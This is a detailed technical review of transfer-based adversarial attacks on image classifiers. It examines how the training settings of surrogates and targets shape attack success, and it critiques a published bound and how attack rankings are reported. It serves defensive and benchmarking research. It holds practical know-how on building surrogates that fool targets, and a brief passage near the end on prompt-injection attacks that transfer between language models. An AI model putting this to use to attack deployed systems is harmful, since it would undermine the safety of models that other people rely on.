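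The two kinds of flatness are related, though. In the 2022 LGV experiments, flatter weights went with broader peaks in pixel space. Adding random noise to the surrogate's weights at each step of the attack improved transfer to all eight targets, by 1 to 21 points, while adding it to the input gradient didn't help. The useful variation evidently comes from how the gradient changes with the weights, which random noise in the input gradient doesn't reproduce.

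The loss can also be too flat, because an attack needs a gradient to follow and a perfectly flat loss has none. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) argues that the finished adversarial example should lie in a flat region where the loss is still high. A flat region of low loss contains only images that the surrogate classifies correctly.

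*Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) combines the two approaches by adjusting the surrogate's weights during the attack. About ten steps lowered the loss by roughly 5% and produced a smoother region than the fixed surrogate's. But optimising the surrogate more strongly did not by itself improve transfer, and the paper attributes its gains to updating the surrogate and the perturbation together.

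## What happens when the target's training settings change?

An attacker can choose the surrogate's training settings but not the target's, which are up to the target's owner. If an ordinary choice such as a lower learning rate could stop transferred attacks, the owner could defend the target with very little effort. To test this, Zimmer and Karame used the same set of surrogates throughout and retrained the target many times, changing one setting at a time.

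Zimmer and Karame's default target was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD for at most 200 epochs. Its learning rate started at 0.1 and declined smoothly, with weight decay of 0.0005, momentum of 0.9 and a batch size of 128. Ten surrogates of various architectures used the same default settings throughout. The Common Weakness attack uses all ten surrogates at once to search for adversarial examples in a flat region of high loss. They applied it to 1,000 test images, with perturbations of at most 8/255, and averaged the results over three training runs.

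They also tried Square Attack, a query attack that needs no surrogate. It makes random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps or discards each one based on the target's output probabilities. They allowed it 500 queries per image.

### Learning rate

The table gives results for a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Target's learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transferred attack | Robust accuracy, query attack |
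|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.004 | 92% | 5% | 21% |
| 0.002 | 91% | 15% | 20% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0002 | 84% | 49% | 15% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

Cutting the target's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 had almost no effect on its robustness to the transferred attack. Nearly all of the improvement came between 0.004 and 0.0002. An experimenter who tried only 0.1 and 0.01 would therefore have concluded that the target's learning rate doesn't matter. Under the query attack, however, lower rates made the target easier to fool.

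Some of the 48% at the lowest rate may come from Zimmer and Karame's counting rule, which treats every unchanged prediction as a success for the target, even if the prediction was wrong. At that rate the target misclassifies 17% of images before the attack. Even if all of those kept their wrong label, the target must have classified at least 31% of the images correctly both before and after the attack. At the default rate the figure was zero, so the counting rule doesn't explain most of the effect.

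On ImageNet the effect was much smaller. Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised robust accuracy under transfer by 9 points, from 11% to 20%, but lowered clean accuracy by 22 points, from 69% to 47%. The counting rule could account for much of the gain in robust accuracy. If one in five misclassified images kept its wrong label, those images would contribute about 11 points to robust accuracy at the low rate and 6 at the default.

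### Batch size, momentum and weight decay

The next table shows what happened when the learning rate stayed at 0.1 and another setting changed, again for a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Setting changed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transferred attack | Robust accuracy, query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size 32 | 94% | 0% | 36% |
| Batch size 512 | 94% | 2% | 33% |
| Batch size 1,024 | 93% | 12% | 36% |
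| Batch size 2,048 | 91% | 27% | 28% |
| Momentum 0.8 | 95% | 0% | 28% |
| Momentum 0.95 | 94% | 0% | 28% |
| Momentum 0.99 | 84% | 4% | 17% |
| Weight decay 0.000004 | 87% | 41% | 26% |
| Weight decay 0.00002 | 89% | 17% | 29% |
| Weight decay 0.0001 | 94% | 1% | 32% |
| Weight decay 0.002 | 93% | 0% | 33% |
| Weight decay 0.01 | 79% | 11% | 16% |

Momentum seems unimportant, but the tested range was narrow. Momentum μ can make the steps up to 1/(1 − μ) times as long, so values from 0.8 to 0.95 are roughly equivalent to learning rates from 0.05 to 0.2 at the default momentum. Changing the learning rate within that range had no effect either. A momentum of 0.99 reduced clean accuracy by 11 points. It corresponds to a learning rate of about 1, higher than any that Zimmer and Karame tried.

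Zimmer and Karame conclude that lowering the learning rate, weight decay and momentum, or raising the batch size, improves robustness to transfer attacks. But robust accuracy also rose when weight decay was far above the default. The 41% robust accuracy at a weight decay of 0.000004 is probably partly due to chance, since 0.000008 gave 18% and 0.000002 gave 27%.

### Where "up to 64%" comes from

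In the abstract of the March 2026 version, Zimmer and Karame write that a lower learning rate improves robustness to transfer "by up to 64%". That figure comes from an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs the owner averages into one prediction. No single network in their experiments gained that much. They tested ensembles of three, five and seven networks. In some, every network trained on all the data, while in others each network trained on a separate share.

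The 64% figure is for three networks trained on separate shares. Their robust accuracy was 66% at a learning rate of 0.001 and 2% at 0.2 or 0.4, a difference of 64 percentage points. At the default rate of 0.1 it was 7%, so an owner who lowered the rate from the default to 0.001 would gain 59 points. The corresponding gain for a single network was at most 49 points.

Their results for MobileNetV2 also include the figure 64%, but there it is the robust accuracy reached, not the gain. An ensemble of five MobileNetV2 networks had a robust accuracy of 12% at the default learning rate and 64% at 0.004, a gain of 52 percentage points.

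### Fewer updates at larger batch sizes

The large-batch target may resist transferred attacks only because it was updated fewer times, without a higher learning rate to compensate. A batch size of 2,048 gives about a sixteenth as many updates per epoch as a batch size of 128, and the learning rate was 0.1 in both cases.

Batch size seems to affect robust accuracy in a way that its ratio to the learning rate doesn't capture, although early stopping may have ended the runs at different epochs. A batch of 2,048 at a learning rate of 0.1 has the same ratio as a batch of 128 at 0.00625, and the same total learning rate summed over all updates. The two settings should therefore give similar results if only these quantities matter. Robust accuracy was 27% for the large batch, but only 5% and 1% for the small batch at the nearest rates, 0.004 and 0.008.

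The experimenter could equalise the number of updates by training the large-batch network for about 3,130 epochs, but that network would then process each image about 16 times as often as the small-batch network.

Splitting the training data also reduces the number of updates. The table shows ensembles trained at the default settings.

| Networks in the ensemble | Maximum updates per network, separate shares | Robust accuracy, separate shares | Robust accuracy, all data |
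|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21,000 | 7% | 0% |
| 5 | 12,600 | 45% | 0% |
| 7 | 9,000 | 63% | 0% |

Averaging several networks didn't help when each had trained on all the data. Training on separate shares helped a great deal, but a network with a smaller share gets both fewer updates and fewer different images. The number of updates can't be the whole explanation, because a single network with a batch size of 1,024 received at most about 8,000 updates and reached only 12%.

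Raising the learning rate in the seven-network ensemble partly reversed the effect. As the rate went from 0.1 to 0.4, accuracy under transfer attacks fell from 63% to 17%, while clean accuracy rose from 86% to 89%. The larger steps apparently made up for some of the missing updates.

### What the bound says about smoothness

Zimmer and Karame explain their results with an upper bound on the probability that an attack transfers. They count a transfer only if both networks are right before the attack and wrong after it. Writing S for the surrogate and T for the target, the bound is

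P(transfer) ≤ R_S / D_S + R_T / D_T

where R is a network's average loss on unchanged images. For each network,

D = m − εB(1 + √((1 + C)/2)) − σε²

Here m is the lowest loss that the network gives to any wrong label on any image, B is the greatest length of its input gradient, and σ is the greatest curvature of its loss with respect to the pixels. A large σ means poor input smoothness. C is the highest gradient similarity between the two networks on any image, and ε is an ℓ2 limit. D is roughly the safety margin left after the attack has done as much as the gradient and curvature allow, and a smaller margin gives a higher bound.

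They argue that a low learning rate makes the target less smooth and its gradients less similar to the surrogate's, and that both changes lower the bound. In the formula, lower similarity does lower the bound, but a less smooth target raises it, because its greater curvature is subtracted from the margin.

Suppose the target has m = 5, B = 2, σ = 4 and R = 0.2, with ε = 0.5 and C = 0.25. Its margin is about 2.2, and its term in the bound is 0.2/2.2, or 9%. Doubling the curvature σ to 8 cuts the margin to 1.2 and raises the term to 17%. If the gradient similarity C also falls to zero, the term is 15%, which is still above the original 9%. In this example, the two changes that Zimmer and Karame attribute to a low learning rate weaken the bound overall.

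The bound is adapted from *TRS* (2021), which draws the opposite conclusion about smoothness. In that analysis, transfer between networks is guaranteed to be low if they are smooth and have dissimilar gradients. Dissimilar gradients alone aren't enough, because the networks' decision boundaries can still lie close together. *TRS* therefore trains the networks in an ensemble to be smooth and different from one another.

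An upper bound also can't show that transfer decreases. If the bound falls from 80% to 60%, the true transfer rate could still rise from 20% to 50%. This bound holds only when both margins are positive, which is unlikely in these experiments. Changing all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74. If a network assigns 99% probability to a wrong label on even one image, m is at most 0.01, and the margin is negative unless the network's gradients are tiny everywhere. A target with a clean error rate of 5% has almost certainly made such a mistake.

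Zimmer and Karame's measurements are more informative than the bound. They computed the curvature on 100 images and found that it increased as the learning rate fell. They also compared the target's gradients on all 10,000 test images with those of a surrogate trained at a learning rate of 0.1. The median cosine similarity was about 0.25 when the target's learning rate was high and approached zero when it was low. With a cosine near zero, Demontis and colleagues' approximation implies that a small step along the surrogate's gradient would barely raise the target's loss on a typical image. Lower gradient similarity could therefore explain the result even if smoothness had no effect.

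### Is the target robust, or just unlike the surrogates?

Gradient similarity is a property of a pair of networks, so the learning-rate experiment has two possible interpretations. A low rate might make a target hard to attack from any surrogate, or it might only make the target different from surrogates trained at 0.1. The surrogates all kept this default rate, so each reduction in the target's rate also increased the mismatch. Zimmer and Karame do not include surrogates trained like the low-rate target, though an attacker who knew or guessed the target's learning rate could easily train some.

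The query attack is useful here because it involves no surrogate. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 reduced robust accuracy under this attack from 26% to 13%. On ImageNet, lowering it from 0.1 to 0.001 reduced robust accuracy from 34% to 12%. A low learning rate therefore improved robust accuracy only under the transferred attack and did not make the target robust in general. Adversarial training, which Zimmer and Karame used for comparison, produced a single network with robust accuracy of about 69% under the transferred attack and 68% under the query attack.

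Smaller differences under the query attack deserve little weight, because the same default configuration had a robust accuracy of 26%, 28%, 29% and 34% in the four single-setting experiments. The fall to 13% is well outside this range, but most of the changes with batch size and moderate weight decay are not.

Zimmer and Karame attribute the contrast to smoothness. A less smooth target has a decision boundary that bends more, so an example made on a smooth surrogate can fail to cross it, while a search that queries the target can find a place where the boundary is close to the image. This could be true, but it doesn't rule out a mismatch between surrogate and target as a cause, because a less smooth surrogate might have a boundary that bends in similar places.

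The best evidence that matching settings can matter is a weight-decay experiment by Gubri and colleagues. They tried seven values for the surrogate, from 0.000005 to 0.005. The targets' value, 0.0005, gave the highest average success rate for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 surrogates. ResNet-18 surrogates did best with less weight decay, which Gubri and colleagues suggest helps a small network approximate the more complex functions of larger targets.

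However, 0.0005 is also a standard value that produces accurate CIFAR-10 classifiers, so it might make good surrogates whatever the target used.

Zimmer and Karame's ensembles provide a partial test of whether similarity to the surrogates is what makes a target vulnerable. Over a training run, the total pull of weight decay towards zero is proportional to the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of updates. A network trained on a seventh of the data gets about a seventh of the updates, so it needs seven times the weight decay for the same total pull. If similarity is what matters, the weight decay at which the target is most vulnerable should increase in inverse proportion to each network's share of the data.

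| Target | Weight decay with the same total pull as the default | Weight decay at which robust accuracy was lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, all data | 0.0005 | 0.0002 to 0.002 |
| 3 networks, separate shares | 0.0015 | 0.0008 to 0.004 |
| 5 networks, separate shares | 0.0025 | 0.002 to 0.004 |
| 7 networks, separate shares | 0.0035 | 0.004 |

The agreement is good, which suggests that a setting's total effect matters more than its nominal value. But clean accuracy is also highest at or near these values. Well-trained networks may resemble one another simply because they have learned the task well, so the table can't separate the effect of similar training from the effect of good training.

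BenShmuel remarks that similar settings strengthen early alignment, which fits the mismatch explanation, but he lists only one learning rate and one batch size for each pair, so he doesn't show what happens when they differ. In his long-run experiment, the two networks that shared the low rate were the less aligned pair, which suggests the opposite. If SGD behaves similarly, attacks from a surrogate trained at the target's low rate might not transfer well to the target either. But he used Adam and two-class tasks, so his rates aren't comparable with Zimmer and Karame's.

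Miller and Vosoughi's grid of surrogate and target checkpoints showed that matching the two models' training length doesn't always help transfer. Mismatch is therefore a serious alternative explanation for the learning-rate result, but it hasn't been established. Deciding between the explanations would require an experiment that varies the learning rate of both surrogate and target.

### Settings in combination

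Changing one setting at a time can't show how settings interact, so Zimmer and Karame also used a genetic algorithm to try 100 combinations for each kind of target. The algorithm repeatedly recombined the most successful configurations, meaning those with high clean accuracy and a high score on whichever of the two attacks did more damage. They recommended the best configurations it found.

| Target | Learning rate | Weight decay | Momentum | Batch size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer | Robust accuracy, query |
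|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.13 | 0.00002 | 0.87 | 1,024 | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| 7 networks, all data | 0.14 | 0.0001 | 0.80 | 1,024 | 90% | 47% | 46% |
| 5 networks, separate shares | 0.0017 | 0.005 | 0.82 | 32 | 87% | 62% | 44% |
| 3 networks, separate shares with different class proportions | 0.05 | 0.000003 | 0.91 | 32 | 90% | 51% | 47% |

The best single network had a learning rate slightly above the default. It did better on all three measures than any single network in the learning-rate experiment with a rate of 0.0002 or below. A low learning rate is therefore neither necessary for resisting these attacks nor the best way to resist them.

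Combining the settings also gives a larger gain than the separate results suggest. For a single network, a batch size of 1,024 alone gave a robust accuracy of 12%, a weight decay of 0.00002 alone gave 17%, and small changes to the learning rate and momentum did not help. Those figures add up to 29%, but the combination reached 51%. For seven networks trained on all the data, only the batch size helped by itself, giving 11%, while the combination reached 47%.

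The total pull of weight decay may help to explain this. In the single network, weight decay was about a twenty-fourth of the default, and the larger batch allowed about an eighth as many updates. Even over 200 epochs, the total pull would be less than 1% of the default. Training also stopped much sooner, after an average of 41 epochs for the recommended configurations and 186 for the defaults. Zimmer and Karame attribute this to faster convergence followed by earlier overfitting. This target's training was very different from the surrogates', even though its learning rate was similar.

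These results may also overstate the owner's protection. The search selected targets that resist surrogates trained at the default settings, so it could succeed by finding networks unlike those surrogates. An attacker who trained surrogates with large batches and little weight decay might do much better.

### Mixing optimisers and schedules

Zimmer and Karame say that the optimiser and learning-rate schedule have minimal impact on robustness. They cite an earlier paper, *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (Andreina, Zimmer and Karame, 2024), but it tested a different question, namely whether an ensemble becomes harder to attack when its networks use different optimisers, schedules or architectures from one another. That paper used nine optimisers and five schedules, with the learning rate, momentum and weight decay tuned separately for each network.

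A linear regression estimated how much each kind of diversity contributed to robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Mixing optimisers changed accuracy by −0.1 points, mixing schedules by −0.9 and mixing architectures by +0.8, but none of these effects was statistically significant. Independent tuning appeared to add 34.5 points.

That last figure, 34.5 points, combines the effect of tuning with the effect of splitting the data, because the baseline networks came from publicly available training code and used the full training set, while the independently tuned networks trained on separate shares of the data. In Zimmer and Karame's later experiment, splitting the data at unchanged default settings raised robust accuracy by 7, 45 and 63 points for three, five and seven networks, an average of 38. The surrogates and baselines differed between the two studies, but splitting alone could plausibly account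 for most or all of the effect that Andreina and colleagues attribute to tuning. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, the estimated effect of tuning was only 0.3 points, though the baseline was already so robust that there was little room for improvement.

A target's optimiser may matter more than the small effect of mixing optimisers suggests. Each network used a learning rate retuned for its optimiser, which would remove much of the difference in step size between, say, SGD and Adam. An owner who switches between them without changing the learning rate could still get a very different transfer result.

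## Can the surrogate's training change which attack looks best?

A researcher who proposes a new attack usually compares it with older ones on the same surrogate and the same targets. The surrogate's training can affect which attack performs best, so the comparison may be unfair even though every attack uses the same network.

### Rankings that change with the surrogate

In their 2020 CIFAR-10 experiments, Miller and Vosoughi ran five attacks from both the fully trained and the undertrained ResNet18. Two were the plain iterated attack and the momentum attack. Two more combined each of these with the Intermediate Level Attack (ILA), which takes an existing adversarial example and increases its effect on one of the surrogate's inner layers. The fifth, Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (TAP), is designed to move the surrogate's inner representation of the image as far as possible from that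 of the original image. The table gives the target's robust accuracy in per cent, so lower figures mean stronger attacks.

| Attack | ResNet18 target, fully trained surrogate | ResNet18 target, undertrained surrogate | GoogLeNet target, fully trained surrogate | GoogLeNet target, undertrained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated | 22.40 | 2.20 | 35.42 | 5.61 |
| Momentum | 15.63 | 2.23 | 26.64 | 5.62 |
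| Iterated with ILA | 9.98 | 2.36 | 16.76 | 6.04 |
| Momentum with ILA | 10.39 | 2.41 | 17.09 | 6.35 |
| TAP | 22.83 | 13.44 | 27.96 | 17.18 |

With the fully trained surrogate, adding ILA to the iterated attack cut the ResNet18 target's robust accuracy from 22.40% to 9.98%. With the undertrained surrogate, the iterated attack alone did slightly better, leaving robust accuracy at 2.20% compared with 2.36% when ILA was added. That difference is 16 images out of 10,000, so it is effectively a tie. Once the iterated attack alone has reduced robust accuracy to 2.2%, no other attack can beat it by more than 2.2 points.

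TAP changes rank by a much wider margin. Against GoogLeNet, it beat the plain iterated attack by 7 points with the fully trained surrogate and lost to it by almost 12 with the undertrained one. Two researchers using different checkpoints from the same training run would disagree about which attack was stronger, even if both measured correctly.

Momentum helps an attack escape local maxima, which are points where the surrogate's loss is high but the target's may not be. Miller and Vosoughi found that undertraining the surrogate makes such maxima less common, which is why momentum lost its advantage. The same reasoning probably applies to ILA, since a method that compensates for a weakness in the surrogate helps little once training has removed that weakness.

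The clearest reversals come from 2023 ImageNet experiments in which Gubri and colleagues applied nine attack methods to two ResNet-50 surrogates. They trained one with ordinary SGD and the other with the large-neighbourhood version of SAM, which favours flat regions of the training loss. The table gives average success rates over ten targets at a limit of 4/255. The last two columns show the gain over the plain iterated attack, which succeeded on 17.8% of images with the SGD surrogate and 48.8% with the SAM surrogate.

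| Method | SGD surrogate | SAM surrogate | Gain with SGD, points | Gain with SAM, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV (collects networks at a high learning rate) | 53.5% | 54.7% | 36 | 6 |
| DI (randomly resizes the image) | 47.0% | 72.5% | 29 | 24 |
| SGM (favours gradients that skip layers) | 29.3% | 51.5% | 11 | 3 |
| GN (randomly alters the surrogate) | 27.8% | 52.8% | 10 | 4 |
| SI (rescales the image) | 26.9% | 56.7% | 9 | 8 |
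| MI (momentum) | 26.8% | 59.6% | 9 | 11 |
| RAP (seeks flat regions in pixel space) | 26.2% | 56.2% | 8 | 7 |
| VT (smooths the gradient locally) | 24.9% | 59.4% | 7 | 11 |
| NI (momentum that looks ahead) | 22.3% | 46.5% | 4 | −2 |

LGV came first with the SGD surrogate and sixth with the SAM surrogate, while VT rose from eighth to third. The rank correlation between success rates on the two surrogates is only 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, so an attack's rank on one surrogate barely predicts its rank on the other.

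No success rate here was above 73%, so the 100% limit can't explain the result. At 2/255, where success rates were even further from that limit, LGV did better than DI with the SGD surrogate (24.8% to 22.1%) but worse with the SAM surrogate (25.2% to 42.0%).

With the SAM surrogate, all three methods that vary the surrogate itself (LGV, SGM and GN) lost most of their gain. This fits the repair explanation, because SAM had already made the surrogate less idiosyncratic. RAP, which looks for flatness in the pixels instead of the weights, kept nearly all of its gain, and Gubri and colleagues conclude that SAM and RAP address separate problems. But repair doesn't explain every result, since momentum and VT gained slightly more with the SAM surrogate than with the SGD one.

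LGV trains the surrogate further with ordinary SGD, which may undo much of what SAM achieved. This seems to have happened in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, and it would explain why LGV reached about 54% from either starting point. An attack that retrains the surrogate ends up using a different surrogate from the other attacks, even if they all start with the same network.

### What a model name leaves out

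Most researchers download a trained ImageNet surrogate rather than train their own, and report its architecture, for example "ResNet-50". Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, offers two sets of ResNet-50 weights, and PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision's Latest Primitives* (2021) gives the training recipe for each.

| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 90 | 600 |
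| Batch size | 256 | 1,024 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, divided by ten every 30 epochs | 0.5, after a five-epoch warm-up, then a smooth decline to zero |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.00002, with none on normalisation layers |
| Changes to training images | Random crops and flips | Also random distortions, erased patches, Mixup and CutMix |
| Label smoothing | None | 0.1 |
| Averaging of weights during training | No | Yes |
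| Clean accuracy | 76.1% | 80.9% |

The architecture is the same in both columns, but nearly every training setting is different. The old weights come from about 450,000 updates and the new ones from about 750,000. *ResNet strikes back* (2021) adds three more recipes, of 100, 300 and 600 epochs, which replace the usual cross-entropy with a binary version that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. If an attacker uses ordinary cross-entropy to make adversarial examples on such a surrogate, the attack raises a loss that the surrogate was never trained to lower.

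PyTorch's *Introducing TorchVision New Multi Weight Support API* says that users of torchvision's older interface had to look for the training recipe behind their weights in outside sources and documentation. The newer interface gives each set of weights its own name and links it to its recipe, but if a paper reports only "a pretrained ResNet-50", readers still can't tell which recipe was used.

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues recommended that researchers use torchvision's updated ResNet weights, because these were trained with stronger augmentation and are more robust. They suggested the library's "DEFAULT" option, which loads whichever weights its maintainers currently prefer. The same line of code could therefore load different weights after an update, so a paper also needs to name the exact weights it used.

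Wang and colleagues don't report how much transfer changes between the old and new weights. Their recommendation makes most sense for targets, since a defender would probably deploy the more accurate network. It is more doubtful for surrogates, because the new recipe includes several techniques that made surrogates worse in controlled tests.

### Augmentation makes better classifiers and worse surrogates

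Data augmentation means changing the training images, or sometimes their labels, so that the network can't rely on their exact details. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested four common kinds. Mixup blends two images and their labels. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion. Cutout blanks out part of the image. Label smoothing leaves the image unchanged but trains the network to give the correct class slightly less than full probability.

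They trained ResNet18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 with a mild and a strong version of each. The table shows how often untargeted attacks from these surrogates fooled a ResNet50 target.

| Surrogate training | Success at 4/255 | Success at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.3% | 92.8% |
| Mixup, mild / strong | 34.7% / 18.5% | 76.6% / 49.9% |
| CutMix, mild / strong | 29.3% / 13.5% | 63.3% / 29.4% |
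| Cutout, mild / strong | 51.5% / 37.7% | 93.0% / 84.7% |
| Label smoothing, mild / strong | 33.4% / 32.8% | 59.9% / 65.3% |

Strong CutMix reduced the success rate at 4/255 to a quarter of its standard value. Mild Cutout made little difference, though it slightly raised the rate against some targets. The pattern was similar on ImageNette. Against a DenseNet121 target at 16/255, for example, strong CutMix lowered the success rate from 81.4% to 18.3%, while strong Cutout lowered it only to 75.0%.

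Zhang and colleagues explain this by a shift in the data. A surrogate trained on blended images learns a slightly different task from a target trained on ordinary ones, so its gradients point in different directions. All four techniques reduced gradient similarity, and their stronger versions generally reduced it more. Label smoothing improved input smoothness on both datasets but still made transfer worse, so the loss of gradient similarity must have outweighed the gain in smoothness.

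Clean accuracy is also a poor guide to choosing a surrogate, because the augmentations that produced the most accurate classifiers produced the least transferable attacks. Zhang and colleagues note that their results conflict with an earlier large study in real-world settings, which found no strong link between augmentation and transfer. Many other properties of the surrogates also varied in that study, which could have hidden the effect.

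The new torchvision recipe uses Mixup, CutMix, label smoothing and random erasing, which resembles Cutout. Its ResNet-50 should therefore be a weaker surrogate than the old one. This isn't certain, because the recipe also changes the learning rate, training length and weight decay, and averages the weights. Gubri and colleagues found that weight averaging improved transfer slightly.

CutMix isn't harmful in every combination. Wang and colleagues include a method called Dark Surrogate Model, which trains the surrogate on CutMix images to match an existing network's output probabilities. At 16/255, attacks from this surrogate fooled a VGG-16 target on 96.5% of images, compared with 57.9% for the momentum attack on an ordinary ResNet-50. The two surrogates differ in more than CutMix, so the comparison doesn't show that CutMix helped, only that attacks from a surrogate trained with it can transfer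 very well.

Regularisation, by contrast, mostly improved transfer, but the benefit depended on the target and the perturbation limit. At 4/255, penalising the input gradient helped against VGG16 but lowered the success rate against DenseNet121 from 70.7% to 63.7%. At 8/255, it helped against both. Someone who tested only one target at one limit could have concluded that the penalty improves surrogates or that it worsens them, depending on which pair they chose.

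### Does a more robust surrogate transfer better?

Adversarial training changes a surrogate more than any of these techniques, and two recent studies seem to disagree about whether it helps the attacker.

In November 2025, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* compared nine attacks on surrogates with and without a defence against adversarial examples, most often adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, defended targets misclassified 12.28% of images without an attack. The best attack from an undefended surrogate raised this to 16.89%, and the best from a defended surrogate raised it to 29.47%. A benchmark that used only undefended surrogates would therefore have understated the error rate by 12.58 points.

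The corresponding figure for ImageNet is 4.22 points, but it comes from a game rather than a single pair of networks. The defender chooses a defended or undefended target, and the attacker chooses an attack and a kind of surrogate without knowing the defender's choice. If both play optimally, the expected error rate is about 36.2%, compared with 32.0% if the attacker may use only undefended surrogates.

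The type of surrogate also changed which attack was best. The next table shows how many percentage points five of the nine attacks added to the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 targets.

| Attack | Undefended surrogate | Least robust defended surrogate | Median defended surrogate | Most robust defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 4.61 | 9.12 | 10.12 | 10.64 |
| Admix | 4.25 | 11.72 | 15.56 | 15.51 |
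| PGN | 3.74 | 10.61 | 16.02 | 13.55 |
| VNI-FGSM | 3.40 | 10.33 | 17.19 | 15.56 |
| LGV | 3.06 | 9.28 | 6.37 | 3.80 |

OPS, which combines gradients from many randomly altered copies of the image, was the best of the nine attacks from the undefended surrogate but only fifth from the median defended one. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, whose default surrogate is an ordinary ResNet-50, OPS had the highest average success rate in its category, at 91.2% against 76.4% for the runner-up. A reader of that benchmark might reasonably choose OPS, but other attacks would work better with a defended surrogate, at least at the smaller limits of the November study.

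Defended surrogates were a poor choice for attacking undefended targets. On CIFAR-10, the average error rate over the nine attacks was 77.4% with undefended surrogates and 28.2% with the best defended one. The exception was LGV, which reached 95.5% even from the most robust surrogate. The study suggests that LGV's extra training, which uses no adversarial examples, turned the defended surrogate back into something like an undefended one.

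*Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) reached a more general conclusion in favour of adversarially trained surrogates. On ImageNet, it compared four architectures as surrogates and eight larger networks as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The table gives the targets' average accuracy.

| Target | No attack | Attack from ordinary surrogates | Attack from adversarially trained surrogates |
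|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

Both studies found that defended targets are far more vulnerable to attacks from defended surrogates than to attacks from undefended ones. In *Defense That Attacks*, this was true of all 32 surrogate-target pairs. Their results differ for undefended targets. In *Defense That Attacks*, the adversarially trained surrogate did better in 27 of the 32 pairs, whereas the November study found a large advantage for undefended surrogates.

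The five exceptions were mostly pairs from the same family of architectures. For example, attacks made on an ordinary DenseNet121 reduced an ordinary DenseNet201's accuracy to 8.5%, while attacks made on the adversarially trained version reduced it to 12.0%. Ordinary training seems to leave related architectures with shared peculiarities that an attack can exploit, while adversarial training directs the surrogate towards features that unrelated networks also use. *Defense That Attacks* offers some support for this with maps of the pixels that influence a prediction. The map for an adversarially trained DenseNet121 highlighted an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the map for the ordinary version was spread over feathers and background. However, a single illustrated example is weak evidence for such a general claim.

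The paper also describes the attack from one adversarially trained network on another as the strongest combination, because it leaves the lowest accuracy, but this ranking depends on the measure of loss. Adversarially trained targets start from a lower accuracy. The attack from adversarially trained surrogates removed 51 percentage points from these targets and 52 from ordinary ones. As a share of the original accuracy, the losses were 80% and 66%.

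Differences in the strength of adversarial training probably explain much of the disagreement about ordinary targets. *Defense That Attacks* trained its networks on perturbations of at most 2/255 and attacked them at 16/255. The November study took its defended networks from RobustBench, a public ranking, and attacked at the ranking's own test limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, only mild adversarial training improved a surrogate. By that standard, the surrogates in *Defense That Attacks* were mildly trained, and many of those in the November study were probably strongly trained.

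The limit of the attack matters as well. With a MobileNetV2 target on ImageNette, Zhang and colleagues measured the following success rates.

| Perturbation limit | Ordinary surrogate | Adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| 8/255 | 18.3% | 59.3% |
| 16/255 | 49.3% | 97.5% |

The advantage of adversarial training grew from 8 points to 48. On CIFAR-10 against DenseNet121, the adversarially trained surrogate did worse at 4/255 (65.3% versus 70.7%) and equally well at 16/255. A study that attacks at 16/255 is therefore likely to make adversarially trained surrogates look better than a study at 4/255 would.

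The ordinary and adversarially trained networks may also have differed in other training settings. *Defense That Attacks* used TensorFlow's ready-made weights for the ordinary networks and trained only the adversarial versions itself. It trained the adversarial convolutional networks without extra augmentation and stopped early based on their loss on clean images. If some of the ready-made networks had trained for longer or with heavy augmentation, that alone would have made them weaker surrogates. This could easily account for part of the 6-point difference on ordinary targets. The 35-point difference on adversarially trained targets is much harder to explain this way, particularly since the November study found a difference in the same direction with different networks.

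### Evidence beyond image classifiers

Large language models and vision-language models, which process images together with text, are too expensive for most researchers to train even once. Experiments that train the same model many times with different settings are therefore much harder to run with these models than with a CIFAR-10 classifier.

Wang and colleagues review attacks that transfer between such models. For language models, they link transfer to similarities in architecture and in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. For vision-language models, they emphasise the common space in which training places matching images and texts. They also discuss transfer between datasets and between tasks, but they describe no experiment that varies a model's learning rate, optimiser or training length while keeping its architecture and data the same.

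The 2025 prompt-injection study comes closer, because it used checkpoints from a surrogate's fine-tuning and found that the choice of checkpoint could determine whether an attack transferred at all. An affordable next step would be to fine-tune several copies of one released model with different settings. These copies would share most of their training, though, so attacks would probably transfer between them more easily than between models that different companies trained from scratch.

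## How should an experiment control for training settings?

Every network has training settings, so an experimenter can't remove their influence. But the experimenter can vary them in a pattern that separates their effects, and can keep them from distorting the choice of checkpoint, attack step or images. The right pattern depends on the claim the experiment has to support.

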